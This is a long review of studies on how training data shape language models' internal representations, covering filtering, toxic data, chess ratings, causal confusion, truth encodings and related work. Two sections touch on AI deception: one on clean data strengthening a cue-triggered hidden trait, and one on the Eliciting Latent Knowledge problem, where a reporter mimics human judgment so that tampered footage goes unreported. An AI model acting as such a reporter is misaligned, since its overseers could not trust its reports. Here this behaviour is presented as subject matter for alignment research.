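Language models trained with reinforcement learning also generate their own training data. For a mathematics problem, the model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, studied this process in a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

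One study compared all the answers a model produced during training with an equal number from the same model before that training. At first, the model in training solved new problems faster. By the end, it had solved fewer of the training problems in total and produced fewer different answers.

It also produced fewer different answers to problems it had not yet solved, even though these problems contribute nothing to the reward-based part of the update. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, so the difference is zero when all the answers are wrong. Training on solved problems must therefore have reduced the variety of answers to unsolved ones. The two models left somewhat different problems unsolved, which may account for part of the gap.

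Song and colleagues tried rewarding rare answers. If the model has given an answer *N* times to a problem, the bonus is

*b* = min(1, 1/√*N*).

This helped models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve their test results. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. If the constant is 0.5, for example, answers the model has given fewer than four times get a positive bonus, and those it has given more than four times get a negative one. Another version penalizes repeated answers within the latest batch. Both versions improved accuracy on test problems and reduced the loss of variety.

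The study counts final answers, so it measures only behavior. A model that has stopped giving certain answers may have lost the ideas behind them, or it may still represent them, as Maia-2 does with chess concepts at low ratings. Probes on the same problems before and after training could help show which happened.

### Adding an agent's mistakes to expert data

An agent can also generate data to broaden a fixed set of demonstrations. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model visits the states in an expert's records, proposes several other actions and tries them. On a travel website, for example, it might enter an invalid date and record the error message. The method needs no rewards. The attempts come from the initial model, so the data don't narrow as the agent improves.

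The researchers used these attempts in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict what happens after each action and then learns to imitate the expert. In the second, the model compares the outcomes, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed.

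| Task | Imitation only | With predicted outcomes | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar settings | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments and with all three models, though some gains were below one percentage point. In online shopping, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to outperform imitation of the full set. When the researchers continued training with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, the models with early experience still outperformed the imitation-trained ones.

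The outcomes seem to matter more than the mistakes alone. A model trained to prefer the expert's actions over the same alternatives, but not shown what they led to, scored only 53.1 percent in online shopping, although its training was also unstable. Explanations written without access to any outcomes lowered the score to 25.0 percent.

Predicting outcomes changes both the training target and the coverage of the data, so comparing this method with imitation can't separate their effects. Performance rose as the researchers tried more alternatives per state, which suggests that breadth helps, although more alternatives also mean more data. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as internalizing how the environment works, but they measured only its task performance. They did not probe or edit its activations to test whether it represents the environment differently from a model trained by imitation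 alone.

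## Selecting and mixing text for pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict a huge corpus of text. Each document is a trajectory, with words as the actions and the author as the behavior policy. The developer can choose which documents the model sees and how often, but can't change how the authors wrote.

If author *a* accounts for a share *w*_a of the corpus and writes document *x* with probability P_a(*x*), the corpus has the distribution

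P(*x*) = Σ *w*_a P_a(*x*).

A filter that keeps document *x* with probability *k*(*x*) changes the document distribution from P(*x*) to one proportional to *k*(*x*)P(*x*). Developers also use domain-level mixing, which *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes as setting the proportion of each data source. Some developers have another model rewrite documents, which goes beyond curation because it produces new trajectories.

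### Removing one side of a contrast

Suppose some authors are hostile and the rest are civil. At some point in a sentence, a hostile author uses an insult half the time and a civil author never does. The earlier sentences reveal which kind of author is writing. How much does tracking the tone help a model?

If a share *r* of the documents are hostile, an insult follows with probability *r*/2. A model that ignores the tone has an average loss of at least H(*r*/2) bits at this point. A model that uses the tone can reach a loss of one bit in hostile documents and zero in civil ones, or *r* bits on average.

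| Hostile documents | Lowest loss without the tone | Lowest loss with the tone | Value of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.286 | 0.100 | 0.186 |
| 40% | 0.722 | 0.400 | 0.322 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing the tone helps prediction most when 40 percent of documents are hostile, and doesn't help when none or all of them are. Once a filter has removed every hostile document, "no insult" is always the right prediction in this example, so the filter makes insults less likely but also removes the reason to encode what makes text hostile. If the filter leaves 1 percent of hostile documents, knowing the tone still helps about a tenth as much as it does at the peak.

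A change elsewhere in the corpus can also make a variable less useful. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studied how a model with 11.5 million parameters handles a grammatical rule about whether a person's name overrides the more frequent pronoun. It reports that filtering can remove a rare rule like this from the model without deleting any example of it from the corpus, and that the change doesn't show up in the training loss.

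### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model needs toxic text to form a good representation of toxicity. (The first author also led the Othello-GPT study.) They began with a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. Twelve directions can't all be perpendicular in so small a space, so some have to overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature,

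E_i = max |*v*_i · *v*_j| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If two features overlap a lot, editing one also changes the other. Features with little training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added data.

They then trained Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, and each model saw between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens.

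To measure how separable toxicity was, they trained linear probes to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones, one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained with none. But the number of heads with especially high accuracy also grew, and these heads matter for the next step.

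Li and colleagues used the probes to steer the models by shifting the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity while a model wrote. They compared this with prompting for respectful output and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model further on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP). The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method harmed the model's general ability.

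| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
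| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model, but it was less toxic under every treatment in the table.

The same steering strength did more harm to the model trained on 4chan, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. On ToxiGen, that model still has a large advantage, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85 against 19.8 at 2.88 for the other model. On RTP the advantage disappears (14.3 against 13.3). The losses are nearly equal in the DPO results, so these are probably better evidence that toxic pretraining data made toxicity easier to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained much less, leaving a ToxiGen score of 37.6 with 10 percent 4chan and 39.3 with none.

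Separability alone doesn't explain why 10 percent worked best for steering. The models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving as the share of 4chan grew, but above 10 percent the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan. The best share may also differ in larger models. *Repetition Mismatch* argues that the usual small experiments with data mixtures don't scale, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

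Posts on 4chan differ from web pages in topic, style and format as well as toxicity, so the added contrast was partly between two sources. Training another model with the same amount of harmless forum text instead would show how much of the effect came from toxicity.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on only safe text for the first 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. They then added examples of refusals and harmful documents that another model had rewritten to explain the risks. In some runs, they also flagged harmful text with a marker. They trained one further model on only safe text.

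Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. This is consistent with the idea that a model needs contrasting examples, although the rewritten documents also taught the model other things. The earlier the researchers introduced the rewritten documents, the better linear probes could separate safe from harmful text. But the models with the most separable representations weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. Before any further training, introducing the documents after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining gave better results than introducing them from the start. Introducing them from the start worked best when sampling rejected continuations likely to lead to the marker.

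A change in the mix can also affect concepts it doesn't target. In *Double Trouble* (2026), adding a second language to the pretraining data of models with 310 million parameters changed how they arranged English concepts internally. The changes were larger than the differences between English-only models trained with different random seeds. But the study trained only one model for each added language and didn't measure whether the outputs changed.

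### Filtering out specific knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) view filtering much more favorably in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96 percent of that stage's documents.

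To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used an existing set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous knowledge. Many were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for chance. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their knowledge of other subjects showed no apparent loss.

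The filtered models also resisted relearning when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by methods applied after pretraining. If the knowledge had still been in the weights, it would probably have come back much sooner. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes part of this inference, because the speed of relearning can also depend on the form in which the attacker receives a model's weights.

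The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could evidently still understand such text but lacked the stored facts. O'Brien and colleagues leave it to later work to examine what this ignorance looks like inside the network.

In both studies, a model learns less about whatever the filter removes. The studies differ in the filter's purpose and in how much the remaining text can replace what was removed. Toxicity is a general attribute. Insults, stereotypes and angry arguments also occur in text that passes a filter, so a model trained on filtered text can still produce toxic language, but it may be worse at recognizing it. The outcome of a particular laboratory experiment, by contrast, appears in only a few documents, and a model trained without them can't work it out from the rest of the corpus.

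O'Brien and colleagues speculatively draw a similar distinction, between tendencies and precise knowledge. Their evidence comes from models that another group trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. A direct test would apply both kinds of filter to the same corpus and measure knowledge, toxicity and ease of steering in the resulting models.

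Even specific knowledge can be hard to filter out one document at a time. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn capabilities from short passages within documents. Filtering out whole documents to catch these passages also discards a lot of harmless text, so the paper removes individual tokens instead. Its safe test case is preventing models from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology.

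A recent commercial model shows how much of a skill can remain after a developer filters out related training material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing its weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Reuters story, the company removed this material from both the text corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks.

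| Model | Software flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Perhaps the model can build much of this skill from general programming knowledge, which Moonshot wanted to keep. This isn't a clean test of the pretraining mix, because the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The scores also measure only capability, so they don't show whether the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro represent software flaws differently.

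### The same facts in other words

The wording of a fact can determine whether a model is able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person and trained small transformers from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

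In the basic dataset, each person had one biography, and the facts always came in the same order. The other datasets varied the wording, the order or both. The probe results in the table come from just before the first fact in a biography, when the model has read little more than the name.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly | Employer decodable before the first fact |
|---|---|---|
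| One, in the standard order | 9.7% | About 2% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% | 21% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% | 6% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% | 97% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 96.6% | Almost 100% |

The models trained on the basic dataset memorized the biographies almost perfectly, but they couldn't answer most of the questions. A larger model with 682 million parameters, trained on every biography 1,350 times, did no better.

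The reason seems to be that the earlier facts in a biography predicted the employer as well as the name did. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or about 13.4 million combinations, and fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with anyone else in the dataset. The model can therefore predict the employer from the birth date and city without using the name. A question that contains only the name then leaves out the facts the model relies on.

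Shuffling the sentences once per person doesn't solve this, because each person's employer still always follows the same facts. The exceptions are the people whose biographies open with the employer, about a sixth of the total, which would account for most of the 21 percent in the table. With five orders per person, the employer follows different sets of facts, and only the name predicts it every time.

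The probe results support this explanation. When the input was only a person's name, the accuracy of a nearly linear probe closely tracked how well the fine-tuned model answered questions. In another dataset, the birth city always came after the birth date, and probes predicted the city much better once the model had read the date.

Variety in one part of the corpus also helped with the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect. Including questions and answers for half of the people in pretraining also raised accuracy for the other half to 86.6 percent, even with one biography per person.

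These models were small, with at most 682 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up that used biographies of 20 million people and models with a billion parameters. They also report that another group confirmed their findings on Llama-7B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and also treats varied wording as necessary for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorize text.

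The biographies suggest caution in interpreting tests like those in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model that fails a question, even after fine-tuning, may never have seen the answer or may have stored it in a form it can't use to answer that question. O'Brien and colleagues removed the documents from the training data, so missing knowledge is the more likely explanation for their results.

### When clean examples strengthen a hidden behavior

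A document's effect can depend on what else is in the training data, and harmless examples sometimes make a problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on examples that were associated with an unwanted trait and all shared a particular cue. These examples alone had little or no effect. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task without the cue, the models began to show the trait, mainly when the prompt contained the cue.

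Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the problem examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with the trait. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. The digit experiments had the same ambiguity between color and shape, but resolving it here has a harmful result. Clean data on unrelated tasks had a weaker effect or none.

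The regression model doesn't explain every result. For example, one language model learned the trait without any clean data once there were enough problem examples. The experiments cover fine-tuning of two small language models and a simple image classifier, so whether the effect occurs in pretraining is unknown. They measured behavior, not internal representations. Still, they show that a developer can't always judge a set of documents by training on it alone.

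The reverse also seems to hold. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), giving some of the clean answers the same cue as the problem examples weakened the hidden behavior in every setup tested. Clean data can therefore help or harm, depending partly on whether they contain the cue.

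## Variables that describe the source of the data

When records come from many producers, a model can predict them better if it distinguishes between the producers. Suppose half the chess players in a collection are strong and find the best move 80 percent of the time, while the rest are weak and find it 40 percent of the time. A model that doesn't distinguish between the two groups has an average loss of 0.97 bits when predicting whether a player will find the best move, while a model given each player's strength has a loss of 0.85 bits. Over forty moves, the difference adds up to about five bits.

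The earlier moves in a game are evidence of the player's strength. In this example, each best move doubles the odds that the player is strong, and any other move triples the odds that the player is weak.

### Player ratings inside chess models

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models learned to track the board by learning to predict the next character of the written game. Their input contained no player ratings.

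Karvonen trained linear probes to estimate White's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap is small partly because most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900. Probes that only had to separate players below 1550 from those above 2050, an easier task, reached 90.5 percent accuracy on the larger model, 88.6 percent on the smaller one, and about 70 percent on untrained networks.

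To test whether the models used this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added this "skill vector" to the activations, or subtracted it, while the models played Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. The table shows win rates over 5,000 games, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and opening | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
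|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Smaller, normal | 5.5% | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 3.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence, because many kinds of damage to a network would make it play worse. The gain after random openings is more convincing. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak players' moves, so the model predicts weak moves from then on. The rating probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. In the example above, ten failures in a row would multiply the odds of a weak player by about 59,000, and it would take sixteen best moves in a row to reverse this.

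Random openings don't generally reduce the better player's advantage. In a test Karvonen reported in the comments on an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Stockfish at level 2 scored 81.2 percent against level 0 both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves. Unfamiliar positions may still explain part of the drop in the models' win rate, since adding the vector recovered only about half of the loss.

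The same inference could explain some of the bad moves that other chess models make after random openings, but not the illegal ones, because even weak players' recorded moves are legal.

### Playing better than the players

A model can play better than the players it learned from without inferring who they are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess transformers on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively, and varied the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its predicted probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable option. Near 0, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of about 1500, above every player they had learned from, but the 1500 model did not surpass its players.

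The theory assumes *k* experts, each equally likely to have chosen the move in any given position. A perfect imitator then learns the average of their probabilities,

f̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ f_i(*y* | *x*).

If a model samples from the average of the experts' distributions, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote.

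Suppose players find the best move in some position 40 percent of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad moves. Each bad move then has a probability of 10 percent, so a model trained on their games and sampled at low temperature almost always plays the best move. But if the other 60 percent of their choices are all the same bad move, the model almost always plays that move instead. In this example, lowering the temperature helps only when the players make different mistakes.

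This is why the data have to be varied. Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. That may be why the third model gained nothing, though the size of the network is another possible reason. Karvonen's larger model, which also has 50 million parameters, learned from games with an average rating of 1690, but its score against Stockfish implies a rating of only about 1440.

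In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to written facts. They simulated authors who wrote about a fictional world and held randomly chosen false beliefs about part of it. A model trained on text from 100 authors, each correct on only 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

Real authors often share misconceptions, so the most common answer among them can be wrong. The model can still be accurate if authors write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each author knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, and the model reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough authors and they kept to their specialties. The model doesn't have to identify the author in either experiment, because the right answer is usually the most common one in the text.

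Questions that combined facts from two specialties were harder, since no author knew both. A billion-parameter model answered 34 percent of them correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 percent correctly.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Traces of the source's own behavior can mislead an imitator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees only the road, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Because braking lasts for many video frames, the light is an excellent predictor of the driver's current action, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When that network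 drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

The training loss can be low even if a model ignores the road and only copies the driver's last action. If a driver starts or stops braking once every 50 frames, predicting the same action as in the last frame is right 98 percent of the time. A predictor that uses only this rule has a loss of about 0.14 bits per frame, so learning to use what the driver sees on the road can reduce the loss by at most that amount.

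de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several control tasks and video games. Networks with and without this information predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they had to act, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert better and scored lower. The paper also cites another group's driving experiment, in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the driver better but had about twice as many collisions.

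Their remedy is to train one policy that works with any subset of the input variables, then identify the right subset. The learner can try different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods require information that the original recordings don't contain. *GABRIL* (2025) instead records where the demonstrator is looking and uses this to direct the learner's attention.

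The problem also occurs with variables other than past actions. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl, so it may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. But past actions are an especially common case because any imitator with a memory has access to them.

### Demonstrators who know more than the learner

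An imitator can fail because it has too little information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every logged game ends with a prize.

An expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that box. A model that learns to imitate the expert from a log, without knowing where the prize is, will open either box with equal probability. It will then predict a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knew. In the log, opening a box was always followed by a prize.

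Let θ be the location of the prize and *a* the chosen box. Watching the expert, one should update to P(θ | *a*). A choice made without knowing θ reveals nothing about it, so the right belief is

P(θ | do(*a*)) = P(θ).

Rewards don't quickly correct the error. In another example from the paper, one of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the imitator plays machine 1 and wins nothing. What probability should it now assign to machine 1 being the best?

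| How the imitator treats its own choice | Before playing | After choosing machine 1 | After winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| As its own | 20% | 20% | 8% |

The loss should lower the probability that machine 1 is the best, but the deluded imitator now assigns this a higher probability than it did at the start. In the paper's sample runs, two of the three deluded imitators settled on the wrong machine, while all three imitators that treated their choices as their own had mostly switched to the best one by the end.

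More demonstrations don't help, because even a log of every possible sequence would contain only choices by someone who knew which machine was best. The paper's solution is to have the expert, who still knows this, show what it would do at each point in the imitator's own games. The problem also largely disappears when the observations reveal the hidden variable.

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models, which process their own earlier sentences in the same way as text written by people. If a restaurant assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat that guess as evidence about the menu. Something similar may happen to Karvonen's chess models after a random opening, when each weak move they make is further evidence that the player is weak.

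### Truth as a trait of authors

Documents contradict each other about facts, so a model can predict a text better if it knows how reliable the author is. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood this way. No author is right about everything, but truthful authors may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model can group them into a "persona". It can then infer from a prompt whether a truthful persona is likely to be speaking.

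The first test used Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Linear probes on the question alone did better than chance at predicting whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, but they were far from reliable, scoring about 65 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

In the second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers and tested it on unrelated questions.

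| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA (human ratings) | Truthful answers, other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality provides no information about the climate, so the model must have learned something more general. Part of that could be a habit of answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often right on TruthfulQA. On the other set of misconceptions, true answers raised the score by only about five percentage points, well within the margin of error, while false answers lowered it by 23.5 points.

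### Naming the source

The persona hypothesis also predicts that a model can't learn a general notion of truthfulness unless truthful authors resemble each other. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on arithmetic equations that each began with a source label. Every operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Some sources mostly used the true meanings, and others mostly used the false ones.

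Four of the seven sources never used one of the operators in training. If the remaining sources included a group that was truthful about everything, the model gave true answers on the missing operator for a truthful source and false answers for an untruthful one. In another version, each of the remaining sources was truthful about a different pair of operators. The model then tended to give false answers even for the most truthful source, because the source most similar to it had used the false meaning.

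The label therefore identified the source, but what the model learned about an unfamiliar topic depended on how the sources' beliefs were related. The experiment can't separate truth from group membership, because the researchers randomly chose which meaning of each operator was true, so "true" only meant what one group of sources tended to write. In real text, true statements may also be easier to predict because they are consistent with one another.

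A label makes the source an observed variable instead of a latent one. In the chess example at the start of this section, a model given the player's strength as a label would have the full benefit of that information from the first move. But training would reward the model less for learning to infer strength from the moves, which could be a disadvantage if it is later used without labels.

### True statements that occur together

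Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the labels and any differences in style. Each training sequence contains two statements, such as one giving a country's capital and one giving a person's nationality. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible answers, knowing whether the first statement was true reduces the loss on the second by the binary entropy H(ρ), which is one bit for ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits for ρ = 0.99.

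With ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches. It then completed the second statement with the memorized answer whether or not the first was true. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false sequences, and at about the same time the model became less confident in the memorized answer after a false statement. The encoding appeared later at ρ = 0.999 and did not appear when every training statement was true. Similarly, representing toxicity would not help a model predict its training text if all of that text were civil.

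The network compares the answer it has memorized with the one in the text. If they match, their contributions to the activations largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident than when the answers differ.

Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed news articles to show that falsehoods cluster in real text. Annotators had labeled events in the articles as certainly true or certainly false, and two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weaker support than it seems, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. In "The factory did not close", the closure is a "false" event even though the sentence may be true.

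The evidence from Llama-3-8B is more direct. The model's probability for the correct answer to the next statement was only about a fifth as high after two false statements as after two true ones. Shifting its activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones tended to raise this probability, even after false statements.

In these experiments, "true" means the answer that occurs most often with a subject in the training data, so a misconception that most authors share would count as true. An encoding of this kind is useful for detecting statements that differ from the corpus's usual answers, but it can't detect errors that the corpus usually repeats.

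### What is so, and what a person would say

The distinction is central to the problem set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

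A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to judge. Two very different reporters could result:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so error-free training data can't distinguish them, just as ordinary CoinRun levels can't distinguish the coin from the right end of the level. Their answers differ when the footage would fool a person.

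The best argument for expecting the direct translator is that it only has to find the relevant part of what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract, so an accessible encoding of the diamond's location would make translation more likely. Some evidence suggests that such encodings exist in language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a study of deliberately "quirky" models in which linear probes could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong.

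Training may favor the human simulator because the labels come from people. If people misjudge one training case in a hundred in a predictable way, a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and has zero loss. A translator that can't predict which labels are wrong has a loss of at least 0.08 bits per answer. Translation may also be difficult if the predictor's concepts don't match human ones. If the reporter is built from a language model, pretraining has already taught it to predict what people write, which also favors the simulator.

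Attempts to penalize the simulator face related difficulties. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from the observations. But a simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. If simulation is much simpler than translation, this strategy is also simpler than translation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal diagrams to state the problem formally. It also describes a natural but undesirable way for an agent to generalize, which is to give answers that people would rate as true.

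Neither side's argument settles which reporter training would produce. In CoinRun, including a few training levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference. The equivalent here would be cases where the footage fools people but the labels are still right. Developers can stage some of these cases, but not ones too sophisticated for anyone to recognize.

Researchers can at least compare a model's answers with its other behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. So the probabilities that capable models state seem consistent with their other responses. This doesn't rule out a human simulator, because a model that always responded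 like a well-informed person could be equally consistent.

### Models as characters

If a language model learns to imitate many authors, the character it is currently imitating affects which of its knowledge it uses. Karvonen's models played much better when he changed only their estimate of the players' skill. The arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues show more directly that knowledge and character are separate. Just before the model answered, linear probes could read the true answer with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96 percent, whichever source the label gave. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 24 to 48 percent. The model apparently computed both answers and then chose the one that matched the source. This could explain why fine-tuning on a few true answers has such broad effects, since it only has to change which answer the model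 chooses.

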